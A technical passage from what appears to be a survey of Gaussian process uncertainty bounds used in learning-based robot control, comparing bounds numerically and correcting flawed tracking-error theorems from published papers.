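Control engineers responded by picking a constant factor by hand. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, object that every guarantee built on the theorem is then lost. They point out that a controller is usually designed after the data are in, so there is no need to allow for the most informative data imaginable. Their Theorem 1 uses the measurements actually taken:

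β = B + R √( log det(K + λ̄I) + 2 log(1/δ) )

Here λ is the noise variance assumed in the GP formulas, which need not equal the true noise variance, and λ̄ is the larger of λ and 1. One can compute every term given values for B and R.

The test of the formula used 50 random functions, with 10,000 simulated data sets for each. Each data set had 50 measurements with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. For the squared exponential kernel, the factor β averaged 4.20 at δ = 0.1, 4.45 at δ = 0.01 and 4.88 at δ = 0.0001, so making the allowed failure probability a thousand times smaller raised β by only 16 percent. For the same 50 points, the 2009 formula gives a √β above 1,000. The new bound is still conservative, because it contained the whole function in every repetition, although δ = 0.01 allows it to fail in one data set out of a hundred.

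The theorem is stated for every positive λ, but it is false when λ is far below 1. Suppose f is zero everywhere, R = 1 and λ = 0.01, and the engineer measures ten times at one state. The estimate is then almost exactly the average of ten noise values, with a standard deviation of 0.32. The GP's σ is 0.03 and β is 3.4 for B = 0, so the theorem's 99 percent bound on the error is 0.11. The actual error exceeds this bound 73 percent of the time.

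An earlier version from Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's 2013 thesis avoids this by dividing R by √λ and using log det(I + K/λ). If λ equals R², as is common, the factor becomes

β = B + √( 2G + 2 log(1/δ) )

where G is the information gain of the data at hand. For the two pendulum measurements with B = 2 and δ = 0.01, this is 2 + 4.24 = 6.24.

Fiedler and colleagues have another bound, their Proposition 2, for measurement points fixed in advance and independent noise. It limits the error by

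Bσ(x) + R ‖h(x)‖ √( N + 2√(N log(1/δ)) + 2 log(1/δ) )

This bound needs no determinant and remains valid for small λ. Its drawback is that the last square root grows from 9.5 for 50 measurements to 34 for 1,000.

### Treating the function as a random draw

In 2019, Lederer and colleagues criticized the norm-based bounds for relying on constants that nobody can compute or check, such as G_N and the RKHS norm of a robot's dynamics. They instead assume that f is a random draw from the GP with the chosen kernel and that the noise is Gaussian. The GP's own error bars are then correct at any single state, and they extend this guarantee to all states in three stages.

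At any single state x, f(x) is Gaussian given the data, and it deviates from μ(x) by more than √β σ(x) with probability at most exp(−β/2).

**A grid.** Cover the set X with a grid so fine that every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point. The smallest number of grid points that achieves this is the *covering number* M. The chance that at least one of M intervals fails is at most the sum of their individual chances, M exp(−β/2). This is the *union bound*, and it holds however the errors depend on each other. Setting the sum equal to δ gives

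β = 2 log(M/δ)

**Between the grid points.** Let x′ be the grid point nearest to x. Suppose f and μ have *Lipschitz constants* L_f and L_μ, which limit how fast they can change per unit of distance. Moving from x′ to x then changes f by at most L_f τ and μ by at most L_μ τ. The standard deviation changes by at most some amount ω(τ). Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state in X satisfies

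|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ √β σ(x) + γ, with γ = (L_f + L_μ) τ + √β ω(τ)

Lederer and colleagues derive L_μ and ω from the kernel and the data. L_f may come from a rough physical model. If it does not, they derive it from the GP assumption, using the fact that the slope of a random draw from a smooth GP is a draw from another GP. They bound the largest value of that slope with probability 1 − δ_L, and δ_L is added to the failure probability of the error bound.

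The two-state simulation uses a square of edge length 10 containing all the states of interest, with τ = 10⁻⁸ and δ = 0.01. A cube with edge length r in d dimensions needs at most (1 + r/τ)^d grid points, so M is about (10⁹)² = 10¹⁸. Then β = 2 log(10²⁰) = 92 and √β = 9.6. The simulated two-joint robot arm has four states, each ranging from −π to π, so M is about 1.6 × 10³⁵.

| Case | Grid points M | √β |
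|---|---|---|
| One state, exact 99 percent interval | 1 | 2.6 |
| One state, from the formula | 1 | 3.0 |
| Two states, τ = 0.01 | 10⁶ | 6.1 |
| Two states, τ = 10⁻⁸ | 10¹⁸ | 9.6 |
| Two states, τ = 10⁻⁸, δ = 10⁻⁶ | 10¹⁸ | 10.5 |
| Four states, τ = 10⁻⁸ | 1.6 × 10³⁵ | 13.1 |

A guarantee for all states of the two-state system is thus less than four times as wide as an interval for one state, because β grows with the logarithm of the number of grid points. Multiplying that number by a trillion raises √β only from 6.1 to 9.6.

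Keeping γ small takes a very fine grid, with a spacing τ such as 10⁻⁸. This is because ω(τ) shrinks only with the square root of τ and also depends on the number of measurements. With 81 measurements, a noise variance of 0.01 and a squared exponential kernel with s = ℓ = 1, γ can be as large as about 0.1 at τ = 10⁻⁸. At τ = 0.01 it would be about 60, far larger than the rest of the bound. Nobody builds the grid, so making it finer adds no computation. A small τ also keeps an overestimate of L_f from mattering much. In the two-state simulation, the L_f derived from the GP was 10 to 100 times too large but hardly affected the result.

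The count (1 + r/τ)^d is guaranteed to be large enough only up to four dimensions. In higher dimensions, the corners of the grid cells lie more than τ from the nearest grid point. An arm with seven joints has 14 states, so the safe count is (1 + √d r/2τ)^d with d = 14.

The Bayesian assumption is not simply weaker than the norm assumption. For the usual kernels, a random draw from a GP has an infinite RKHS norm with probability one, as Srinivas and colleagues note, because draws are rougher than the functions in the RKHS. The GP prior therefore almost never produces a function that the norm assumption allows. Lederer and colleagues see the small size of the RKHS as a general weakness, since a smoother kernel makes it smaller. For the squared exponential kernel, the RKHS contains only some analytic functions. It excludes the pendulum's −sin x₁, because functions in this RKHS fade to zero far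 from the origin and a sine wave doesn't. But a function with norm 1.44 matches −sin x₁ to within 0.01 at all angles between −2 and 2, so the gap can be small in practice.

The two assumptions also give the 99 percent different meanings. With a norm bound, f is fixed and only the noise is random, so the guarantee holds for each function with norm up to B. In the Bayesian version f is random too, so the bound can fail every time for one particular robot, as long as such robots are rare under the prior. Fiedler and colleagues argue that robust control needs the worst-case guarantee that the norm bound gives. That guarantee requires a value for B, which is at least as hard to justify as a prior.

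### Noise of limited size

If the noise never exceeds a known limit w̄, f can be bounded without using probability. The functions that could be f are all functions g with ‖g‖ ≤ B that pass within w̄ of every measurement. The tightest upper bound on f at a state x is the largest value that any of these functions takes there, and finding it is an optimization problem.

Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, solved this problem in March 2026 in a form that looks like a GP. Divide each noise constraint w_i² ≤ w̄² by a positive number σ_i², and add them all to ‖f‖² ≤ B². Every function that satisfies the separate constraints also satisfies their sum, so the largest value under the summed constraint is a valid limit. That simpler problem has an explicit solution,

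f(x) ≤ μ(x) + β σ(x), with β² = B² + Σ w̄²/σ_i² − yᵀ(K + D)⁻¹y

where D is the diagonal matrix of the σ_i², and μ(x) and σ(x) are the usual GP formulas with σ_i² as the noise variance of measurement i. The lower limit has the same form with a minus sign. Any choice of the σ_i is safe, and the best choice gives exactly the optimal bound. This last step uses *duality*, a theorem of convex optimization under which nothing is lost by combining constraints if their weights are right.

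For the two pendulum measurements with B = 2, w̄ = 0.1 and both σ_i = 0.1, β² is 4 + 2 − 1.16 = 4.84, so β is 2.2. The bound has no failure probability, and the noise may be biased, correlated or chosen by an adversary. But averaging no longer helps, because even if a thousand readings at one state all agree, the noise could have been +w̄ every time.

The result also covers functions with several outputs. Lahr and colleagues simulated the acceleration of a two-dimensional quadrotor as a function of its tilt angle, with wind as the noise. The wind could be eight times stronger horizontally than vertically. Earlier bounds allow only one noise limit for all directions, so they must use the larger one. The comparison measures the width of each bound on a scale where 0 is the optimal bound and 1 is the bound without any data.

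| Method | Width, 100 measurements | Time | Width, 1,000 measurements | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver, directional noise limit | 0.00 | 0.7 s | 0.00 | 303 s |
| New formula, 100 gradient steps | 0.00 | 1.5 s | 0.15 | 5.1 s |
| Iterative method (2023), single noise limit | 0.22 | 0.02 s | 0.19 | 2.7 s |
| Closed formula (2025), single noise limit | 0.70 | 0.01 s | 0.71 | 0.05 s |

All entries are averages. The closed formula misses most of the tightening that the measurements allow. The near-optimal methods take seconds or minutes with 1,000 measurements, which is too slow to use while the robot is moving. An engineer would have to compute the bound in advance or fix the σ_i and accept a wider bound.

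### Separating noise from missing data

The standard deviation σ(x) can be large because the measurements near x are noisy or because there are none. A bound of the form βσ(x) applies the same factor β in both cases. At the angle −2 in the pendulum example, the weights h(x) of the two distant measurements are small, so noise contributes a standard deviation of only 0.02 to the estimate. Abbasi-Yadkori's formula nevertheless allows 4.24 × 0.99, or 4.2, for noise.

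Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, published in May 2026, keep the two sources apart. Their bound has the form

B √( σ²(x) − σ_n² ‖h(x)‖² ) + (noise term)

The square root measures only how much the data leave undetermined. For the noise term, they apply a probability inequality directly to the sum Σ h_i(x) ε_i. The resulting bound holds at each state separately, so they extend it to all states at once with a grid, a union bound and a continuity argument, as in the Bayesian proof. They still assume the norm bound on f.

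The next table applies the formulas to the pendulum example, with δ = 0.01, angles from −3 to 3, and B = 2 where a formula requires a norm bound. In the norm-based rows, f is the function with norm 1.44 that nearly equals −sin x₁.

| Bound on the model error | At angle 0.5 | At angle −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual error | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Pointwise 99 percent interval | 0.49 | 2.5 |
| Norm bound, Abbasi-Yadkori's factor | 1.2 | 6.2 |
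| Norm bound, √N formula of 2021 | 0.70 | 2.1 |
| Norm bound, separated noise (2026) | 0.85 | 2.1 |
| Bayesian bound, τ = 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| Deterministic bound, noise at most 0.1 | 0.42 | 2.2 |

A function with norm at most 2 never exceeds 2 in absolute value, and the estimate at −2 is 0.11, so even without a theorem the error there is at most 2.11. The bound computed with Abbasi-Yadkori's factor is nearly three times as large.

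The larger simulations by Teutsch and colleagues show the same pattern. With up to 1,000 measurements in one to three dimensions, their bound was narrower than Abbasi-Yadkori's in every scenario, and the difference grew with the dimension. The √N formula gave a bound up to 7.5 percent narrower than theirs when data were scarce, but a wider one as its factor grew.

They also tested how the width affects a controller. The test system has one state, an unknown term exp(−x²) sin(10x) in its dynamics, and a safety limit on the next state. At each of 1,000 test states, an optimizer looks for an input that is safe for every function within the error bound. The *success rate* is the share of test states where it finds one. With sub-Gaussian noise, Abbasi-Yadkori's bound had the lowest success rate. The √N formula had a higher success rate than the new bound with few data, by at most 1.1 percent,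 but the new bound did better with more data.

The new method also covers noise with heavier tails, for which the older theorems in this comparison do not hold. For chi-squared noise, which is skewed and occasionally very large, Teutsch and colleagues compared four bounds in the same control problem:

| Bound | What it uses about the noise | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| New, for sub-exponential noise | How fast the tails decay | 71.6% after 1,000 measurements |
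| New, with extreme readings cut off | Second moment of the readings | 0% beyond 50 measurements |
| New, for any noise of finite variance | Variance only | 0% throughout |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan (2019) | Second moment of the readings | 0% throughout |

Knowing only the variance is not enough, because without information about the tails, the union bound makes the factor grow with the square root of the number of grid points instead of with its logarithm. For the 10¹⁸ grid points of the earlier two-state example, the factor would be about 14 billion. The 71.6 percent comes from a single simulated system with one state and a norm bound that the controller knew, so it is weak evidence about robots with many joints. The three zeros are more informative because they show that a valid bound can be so wide that a controller never finds a provably safe input.

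### Sampling whole functions

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, April 2026) replaces the formulas with simulation. The method assumes that the unknown function is a random draw from a distribution that a computer can sample. The distribution need not be Gaussian, and its functions may have jumps. The computer draws many functions that agree with the data up to sampled noise and records the lowest and highest value at each point of a finite grid. A theorem from *scenario optimization* gives a number of draws that is enough for the resulting tube to contain the unknown function with a chosen probability.

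For a grid of 1,000 points, a 90 percent guarantee requires 21,338 sampled functions. The tube is random, so there is also a 0.1 percent chance that it falls short of 90 percent. Only 41 of these functions touch the edge of the tube, and the rest have no influence on it. A refined version of the theorem uses the number of functions at the edge, counted after sampling. It required 1,877 functions in total, 674 of them in the final round, and gave a narrower tube over most of the grid.

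Tokmak and colleagues used the method to tune two gains of a controller for a Furuta pendulum, a hanging rod on a motor-driven rotating arm that the controller balances upright. In 20 trials on the real device, no setting broke the limits on the two angles. The unknown functions in this experiment describe how performance and safety margins depend on the gains, not the dynamics f(x), so the experiment did not test the Lyapunov argument. Using the tubes in a Lyapunov proof would require a continuity argument between grid points, which again rules out jumps. The method needs no RKHS norm, but its guarantee is only as good as the chosen sampling distribution.

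### What each bound requires

In all of these bounds, σ(x) or a similar width shrinks as data accumulate, while the factor in front of it may grow. The last column below describes only the factor, except where noted.

| Bound | Assumption about f | Assumption about the noise | What can be computed | Growth with N measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bound with maximum information gain (2009, 2017) | RKHS norm at most B | Limited size (2009) or sub-Gaussian (2017) | Mostly growth rates; a number takes laborious extra work | With √G_N, and for the 2009 version also a power of log N |
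| Norm bound with the gain of the actual data (2013, 2021) | RKHS norm at most B | Sub-Gaussian | Everything, given B and R | With the square root of the actual gain |
| Norm bound without a determinant (2021) | RKHS norm at most B | Sub-Gaussian, independent | Everything, given B and R | Noise factor grows with √N |
| Norm bound with separated noise (May 2026) | RKHS norm at most B, continuous kernel | Several classes, including heavier tails | Everything, given B and the noise parameters | About √(log N) for sub-Gaussian noise |
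| Bayesian bound on a grid (2019) | Random draw from the GP, Lipschitz | Gaussian, independent | Everything; L_f from physics or from the GP | About √(log N) if the grid is refined as data arrive |
| Deterministic bound (March 2026) | RKHS norm at most B | Known limit, any distribution | Everything, given B and the limit; slow for large N | Optimal bound never widens; with fixed σ_i, the factor can grow with √N |
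| Sampled functions (April 2026) | Random draw from a distribution that can be sampled | Distribution that can be sampled | A tube on a finite grid | No explicit factor; new samples for every data set |

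## From model error to tracking error: the proof step by step

Each of these bounds provides a function η(x) that exceeds the model error at every state in some set, and the stability proof uses nothing else about the learned model. We use η to bound the error term in the derivative of a Lyapunov function, find where the feedback term is larger, and derive a bound on the tracking error. The last step takes only a line or two, but the 2019 paper by Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche makes a mistake in it.

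### A limit on the filtered error

With the GP's posterior mean μ(x) as the model, the controller for the robot joint is

u = −μ(x) + ẍ_d − k_c r − λe₂, where r = λe₁ + e₂

As derived in the first section, the filtered error then obeys

ṙ = (f(x) − μ(x)) − k_c r

Despite the name "feedback linearization", this derivation approximates nothing. The equation is exact for errors of any size.

With η(x) in place of the constant d̄, the earlier calculation for V = r²/2 gives

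V̇ = r (f(x) − μ(x)) − k_c r² ≤ |r| (η(x) − k_c |r|)

so V falls whenever |r| exceeds η(x)/k_c. If η is a constant, |r| eventually stays below any number ρ greater than η/k_c.

Probability enters this argument only through the error bound, which holds at every state of the set with probability at least 1 − δ. If the bound holds, the rest of the proof is deterministic, so the conclusion holds with at least the same probability. With a fixed model, a joint that runs for a year is no more likely to break the limit than one that runs for a minute, because the same function f lies within the bound or outside it throughout.

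*Feedback Linearization based on Gaussian Processes with event-triggered Online Learning* (Umlauft and Hirche, 2019) makes the same point and describes δ as the fraction of plants for which the guarantee fails. That description fits the Bayesian error bound, but the paper's theorem assumes a bound on the RKHS norm of f, so δ there refers to the noise.

### The mistake in the 2019 theorem

Engineers care about e₁ and e₂, not about r. Theorem 4.1 of the 2019 paper by Lederer and colleagues states that, with probability 1 − δ, the tracking error converges to the set where

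‖e‖ ≤ η(x) / (k_c √(λ² + 1))

The square root comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |λe₁ + e₂| ≤ √(λ² + 1) ‖e‖, which shows that r is small if e is small. The theorem requires the converse, but a small r does not imply a small e.

In the plane of e₁ and e₂, the states with |r| ≤ η/k_c form an infinitely long strip around the line e₂ = −λe₁. The theorem's radius is that of the largest circle centered at the origin that fits inside the strip. But V can rise anywhere in the strip, including far outside the circle.

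The published proof correctly shows that V̇ is negative when |r| is large enough, but then claims that V̇ is negative everywhere outside the circle. On the line r = 0, V and V̇ are both zero at any distance from the reference. For example, with λ = 1, an angle error of 100 and a velocity error of −100 give V = 0. The lemma the proof cites requires V to be positive for every nonzero error e, and r²/2 does not meet this requirement because it is zero along that line.

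A constant model error d provides a counterexample, because it leaves an angle error of d/(k_c λ). For k_c = 2, λ = 1 and d = η = 1, this is 0.5, while the theorem allows at most 0.35. The gap widens as λ gets smaller:

| λ | Radius in the theorem | Angle error left by d = 1 | Repaired limit on ‖e‖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 5.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
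| 2 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

All rows use k_c = 2 and η = 1, and the last column follows from the derivation below.

The mistake did not show up in the paper's simulations, probably because η is so wide. With λ = 1, a joint at rest lies outside the stated circle only if the model error exceeds 0.71η. In the two-state simulation, η is about 9.6 posterior standard deviations, so the error would have to exceed 6.8 standard deviations, which practically never happens. With λ = 0.1, an error of about one standard deviation is enough. A Gaussian error is larger than that about one time in three, whereas the theorem allows a failure probability of 1 percent. So the theorem itself, and not only its proof, is wrong for some gains.

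### The repair

The definition of r can be rearranged to

ė₁ = −λe₁ + r

This has the same form as the equation for ṙ, with λ in place of k_c and r in place of the model error. The same argument therefore works a second time. Once |r| stays below ρ, the angle error eventually stays below any number above ρ/λ. Since ρ could be any number above η/k_c to begin with, a slightly smaller choice in the first step absorbs the extra margin, and the result is

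|e₁| ≤ ρ/λ

The velocity error is e₂ = r − λe₁, so

|e₂| ≤ ρ + λ(ρ/λ) = 2ρ

Together these give ‖e‖ ≤ ρ √(4 + 1/λ²). For k_c = 2, λ = 1 and η = 1, ρ is just above 0.5 and the bound on ‖e‖ is 1.12. Both 2019 simulations use λ = 1, where the repaired radius is √10 times the published one (about 3.2 times) for every k_c. The second simulates a two-joint robot arm, and the published region in which the arm is supposed to stay is too small by this standard.

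The limit on the angle error cannot be improved, because a constant model error of size η leaves an angle error of exactly η/(k_c λ). The velocity limit is looser because it covers a jump in r from ρ to −ρ while e₁ is still at its maximum, and r can only change gradually. For k_c = 2, the long-run velocity error cannot exceed 0.5 when λ = 1 or 0.22 when λ = 5, while the formula gives 1.00 in both cases.

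The same repair works for systems with more states. If the plant has n states, each the derivative of the one before, the engineer defines r = (d/dt + λ)ⁿ⁻¹e₁. Each of the n − 1 stages can be undone in the same way, which multiplies the bound by 1/λ. The first error component therefore ends up within ρ/λⁿ⁻¹ of zero, and the bound on each further derivative is 2λ times the previous one.

### The same step with online learning

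The conversion from r to e appears in other papers by the Munich group. Umlauft, Beckers, Kimmel and Hirche proposed a GP-based feedback linearizing controller in 2017, for plants where the factor that multiplies the input is also unknown:

ẋ₂ = f(x) + g(x) u

According to Umlauft and Hirche, the 2017 work used a fixed data set and showed that an ultimate bound exists, but did not give its size. In their article, the controller can add data while it runs, and they quantify the bound when g is known.

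Each update to the model during operation switches the closed loop to a different differential equation, and a system that switches between stable equations can be unstable. The function V = r²/2 avoids this problem because it doesn't contain the model. If V decreases everywhere outside the same region for every version of the model, it is a *common Lyapunov function*, and the order and timing of the updates don't matter.

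The proof correctly shows that r converges to a ball of radius βσ̄/k_c, where σ̄ is the largest posterior standard deviation on the set considered. The theorem then divides by the length of the vector (λ, 1), as the 2019 paper does, so it has the same flaw and the same repair.

For unknown g, the proof contains a related slip. The authors assume a positive definite matrix B with

(g/ĝ) r² ≥ eᵀBe for every e

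where ĝ is the estimate of g. No such matrix exists, since the left side is zero on the whole line r = 0 and the right side is not. The conclusion, that a large enough gain makes the tracking error ultimately bounded, can still be rescued if g/ĝ stays between two positive limits. Write q for this ratio. When q differs from 1, part of the term λe₂ survives the cancellation and feeds e₁ back into the equation for r. The loop from r to e₁ and back amplifies the error by a factor below 1 if

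k_c > 2λ |1 − q| / q

for every value q can take, by a margin. If the estimate ĝ is at most twice the true g and never below it, any k_c above 2λ suffices. Umlauft and Hirche remark that the critical gain cannot be computed without further knowledge. Limits on the relative error of ĝ are enough.

### A Lyapunov function for both error components

In their 2021 article, Lederer and colleagues replace r²/2 with V = eᵀPe, which is positive for every nonzero error. They also simplify the controller by leaving out the term −λe₂. The filtered error then obeys

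ṙ = λe₂ + (f(x) − μ(x)) − k_c r

and r²/2 no longer works on its own because e₂ appears on the right. The error as a whole obeys

ė = Ae + b (f(x) − μ(x))

For the joint, b is the column (0, 1), and A has the rows (0, 1) and (−k_c λ, −k_c). The matrix P solves AᵀP + PA = −I, which has a positive definite solution exactly when the error converges to zero under a perfect model.

With two states, that condition holds for all positive gains. With three or more, it can fail even when the theorem's assumptions hold. They require that e shrinks whenever r does, which was sufficient for the earlier controller. For example, with three states, r = e₁ + e₂ + e₃ meets this requirement, but with k_c = 0.5 the error under the simplified controller grows without limit even if the model is perfect. Restoring the omitted derivative terms, here −e₂ − e₃, makes the loop stable for every positive k_c. Alternatively,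 the engineer can keep the simplified controller and check A directly.

When P exists, the derivative of V is

V̇ = −‖e‖² + 2 eᵀp (f(x) − μ(x)) ≤ −‖e‖² + 2η(x) |eᵀp|

where p is the last column of P. V can therefore rise only in the set

L = { ‖e‖² ≤ 2η(x) |eᵀp| }

In Theorem 16, v is the largest value of V on L. The level set V ≤ v contains all of L, so V falls everywhere outside the level set, and the tracking error ends up inside it. This step avoids the 2019 flaw because a level set of a positive definite quadratic function is an ellipse, which is bounded.

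The theorem also needs a condition that keeps the joint inside X, the set on which η is valid. X₀ is the largest level set of V around the reference that fits into X, and the printed condition is

X∖L ⊆ X₀

This cannot be right with L defined as above. It would put every state of X outside the ellipse X₀, including the corners of a rectangular X, in L, where V may rise. The value v would then be at least the level of X₀, and the final region would not fit strictly inside X.

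The article's wording suggests that the slip came from treating L as if its definition had > in place of ≤. The authors call L the "decrease region" and state in the proof that V̇ is negative on L, which would be true with >. X∖L would then be the set where V may rise, and the printed inclusion would make sense, but v would have to be the maximum over X∖L. The simplest correction is to keep the definition and change the condition to L ⊆ X₀. This ensures that v is no larger than the level of X₀, as the lemma behind the theorem requires.

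### A worked example

The article's two-state simulation uses k_c = 4 and λ = 2. The second row of A is then (−8, −4), and solving for P gives

V = 1.375 e₁² + 0.125 e₁e₂ + 0.1406 e₂²

so P has the entries 1.375 and 0.1406 on the diagonal and 0.0625 off it. Its last column p is (0.0625, 0.1406), with length 0.154.

If η is constant, L consists of two discs of radius 0.154η, centred at ηp and −ηp, that touch at zero error. Every point of L is within one diameter, about 0.31η, of zero, so V falls whenever ‖e‖ exceeds 0.31η. A constant model error of size η leaves the joint at rest with an angle error of η/8 = 0.125η. Since V is constant when the joint is at rest, this error lies on the edge of one disc.

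The general formula for the ultimate bound multiplies 0.31η by the square root of the ratio of P's larger eigenvalue to its smaller one. The eigenvalues are 1.378 and 0.137, so the square root is 3.17 and the bound is 0.97η. Theorem 16 gives a smaller bound because it uses the maximum of V over the two discs. This maximum is 0.0716η², and the level set of V at that value extends to 0.72η.

How much of this is slack? The error equation is linear, so e is a weighted sum of past model errors, and the worst disturbance is the one whose sign always matches the weight. For the angle, it flips between η and −η every 1.57 seconds. This gives exact limits for the two components:

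| Basis for the limit | Angle error | Velocity error | ‖e‖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant model error, joint at rest | 0.125η | 0 | 0.125η |
| Worst varying model error, exact for each component | 0.14η | 0.34η | at most 0.37η |
| Lyapunov function with a better P | 0.15η | 0.38η | 0.39η |
| Theorem 16, maximum of V over the two discs | 0.23η | 0.72η | 0.72η |
| General formula with eigenvalues | 0.31η | 0.97η | 0.97η |

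### Where the slack comes from

The first two rows differ because a guarantee has to cover every model error within ±η, including one that pushes in step with the joint's own oscillation, not because the proof is loose. The actual error f(x) − μ(x) is a fixed function of the state and will rarely behave like that, but the proof uses only the bound on its size.

As in the earlier example with k_c = 2, the eigenvalue formula loses some accuracy because it uses a ball around L. The two discs extend mainly in the direction of p, so most of that ball is empty.

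The rest comes from the choice of P. The equation AᵀP + PA = −I gives equal weight to an angle error of 1 radian and a velocity error of 1 radian per second, although nothing in the problem requires this. The resulting V weighs a squared angle error about ten times as heavily as a squared velocity error. The point of L with the largest V is only 0.27η from the origin, but the ellipse through that point is long and thin, with tips at velocity errors of about 0.72η.

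A different recipe, standard for linear systems with bounded disturbances, chooses P so that V falls whenever it exceeds η². For these gains it gives

V = 46.7 e₁² + 12.3 e₁e₂ + 7.68 e₂²

V̇ ≤ −1.6 (V − η²)

up to rounding. V therefore approaches η² or falls below it, and ‖e‖ eventually stays below any number above 0.39η. This is at most 15 percent above the exact limit. It is also a proof by Lyapunov function, so the method itself is not to blame for the factor of two between this row and Theorem 16. The inequality has the further advantage that it includes a rate: any excess of V over η² shrinks by a factor of five each second.

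The earlier controller keeps the term −λe₂. With k_c = 4 and λ = 2, the repaired argument with r²/2 bounds its angle error by 0.125η, its velocity error by 0.5η and ‖e‖ by 0.52η. This controller damps the velocity more strongly (the lower row of its matrix A is −8, −6), so the joint doesn't oscillate, and an alternating model error causes no more angle error than a constant one.

The small failure probability of 1 percent does little to make the bound conservative, though Lederer and colleagues give it as another reason and the 2019 paper also mentions it. In the formula for η, √β is about 8.5 for δ = 0.01 with the 2021 simulation's grid spacing of 10⁻⁶, and allowing a failure probability of 50 percent would reduce it only to 8.1. The choice of P makes the bound nearly twice as large as it needs to be, and an engineer can avoid this without new data or new assumptions.

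### When the error bound varies over the state space

So far η has been constant, but for a GP it is small near the data and large elsewhere. V then falls when |r| exceeds η(x)/k_c, but this threshold depends on the joint's current state, which is part of what the proof is meant to bound. Using the largest η on the whole set gives a valid bound, but one that is looser than necessary.

A better method is to repeat the argument. For the pendulum joint from the two-point example, with k_c = 2, λ = 1 and a target angle of 0.5, the deterministic error bound is η = 2.2σ. Since σ never exceeds 1, η is at most 2.2 at every angle, so the angle error ends up within 1.1 radians, plus an arbitrarily small margin. From then on the joint stays between −0.6 and 1.6 radians, where η is at most 1.06, which reduces the limit to 0.53. The joint then stays between −0.03 and 1.03 radians, where η is at most 0.42,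 so the limit falls to 0.21 and the process stops.

For a target of −2, far from both measurements, η stays close to 2.2, so the repetition leaves the limit at 1.1 radians. The actual offsets in the two cases were 0.05 and 0.40 radians.

The step can be repeated because each limit confines the joint to a region before the next step uses the smaller η there. The 2019 theorem defines its set without first confining the state, as all states whose error is small compared with η at that same state. This set needn't be a level set of any V, so a trajectory could leave it after entering.

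Moving references add a complication. The 2019 paper draws the set at several moments of a simulation, and it is small whenever the reference passes through the region with data. But the joint needs time to benefit from a better model. Solving the equation for r gives

|r(t)| ≤ |r(0)| exp(−k_c t) + ∫₀ᵗ exp(−k_c (t − s)) η(x(s)) ds

The integral is 1/k_c times a weighted average of the error bounds along the joint's path, with a memory of about 1/k_c seconds. If the joint has been where η is 2.2 for a long time and then enters a region where η is 0.42, the limit on |r| computed from the current η alone drops at once from 1.1 to 0.21. The guaranteed limit is 0.21 + 0.89 exp(−2t), which takes 1.1 seconds to fall to 0.3. The angle error follows with a further delay of about 1/λ. In Theorem 16, L and v likewise depend on the position of the reference, so the trap argument needs one value of v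 that is large enough for every position.

Lederer, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Networked Online Learning for Control of Safety-Critical Resource-Constrained Systems*, handle the variation along the path more generally. They assume that the ultimate bound is an increasing function of the largest model error since the system started, and note that feedback linearization, backstepping and adaptive control satisfy this assumption. The drawback is that this maximum can never decrease. A large model error in the first second, when the joint may be far from its reference, affects the bound permanently, even though its effect on r fades within a few multiples of 1/k_c.

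A varying η also shows where accuracy matters. Lederer, Capone and colleagues (2020), in *How Training Data Impacts Performance in Learning-based Control*, split the derivative of V into a part that the model predicts and parts that come from uncertainty. For the joint with an unknown input factor g,

V̇ ≤ V̇_nom + |∂V/∂e₂| η_f(x) + |∂V/∂e₂| η_g(x) |u|

where V̇_nom is the rate of change if the model were exact, and η_f and η_g bound the errors of the two learned functions. The factor |∂V/∂e₂| measures how strongly an error in acceleration affects V. For V = r²/2 it equals |r|. For V = eᵀPe it is 2|eᵀp|, which in the worked example vanishes where the velocity error is −0.44 times the angle error. At such states, the joint is returning to its reference at a speed where a small change in velocity leaves V almost unchanged, so even a poor estimate of f does no immediate harm.

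The last term grows with the size of the command u, so an error in g matters most when the command is large, for example because the reference demands a large acceleration or the feedback gain k_c is high. If only f is unknown, a higher gain always reduces the limit on r, but if g is unknown too, the gain also multiplies the uncertainty, because u contains the term −k_c r/ĝ. If the relative error in g can reach 100 percent, the true g might be zero, and then no gain guarantees that V falls.

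## Which starting states and which systems the guarantee covers

The proof so far assumes that the error bound η holds at every state the joint reaches. Most theorems that supply η cover only a bounded set of states X, usually a region around the data. A *global* guarantee must cover every starting state, including those outside X, where a controller whose model is good near the data can fail completely.

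### A start beyond the data

Take a system with one state,

ẋ = f(x) + u, with f(x) = x³

The engineer doesn't know f and wants to hold the state at zero with u = −μ(x) − k_c x and a gain of k_c = 4. The GP has the same settings as in the pendulum example, and three measurements at −1, 0 and 1 happen to return the exact values −1, 0 and 1. The learned model is then

μ(x) = 1.143 (k(x, 1) − k(x, −1))

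The model error stays below 0.53 when x is between −1 and 1. By the usual Lyapunov argument with V = x²/2, every trajectory that starts in this interval ends up within about 0.13 of zero.

Further out, the estimate approaches the prior mean of zero. At x = 3, μ is 0.15 while f is 27. The closed loop is then close to ẋ = x³ − 4x, which is positive for every x above 2. With the exact μ, this threshold is 2.07. Every trajectory that starts above it diverges to infinity, and one that starts at 3 does so in 0.07 seconds. This doesn't contradict the error bound, which covers only the interval from −1 to 1.

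Raising the gain k_c moves the turning point to about √k_c, so with k_c = 100 the guarantee covers starting states up to about 10. For any starting region chosen in advance, some gain is high enough, a property called *semiglobal*. But no single gain or finite set of measurements is enough for all starting states.

### How fast the model error may grow

The feedback term grows in proportion to the tracking error, so far from the target it beats any model error that grows more slowly than that. For the two-state joint with k_c = 4 and λ = 2, suppose the model error is at most a + c‖e‖. The function V = eᵀPe from the previous section then satisfies

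V̇ ≤ −(1 − 0.31c) ‖e‖² + 0.31a ‖e‖

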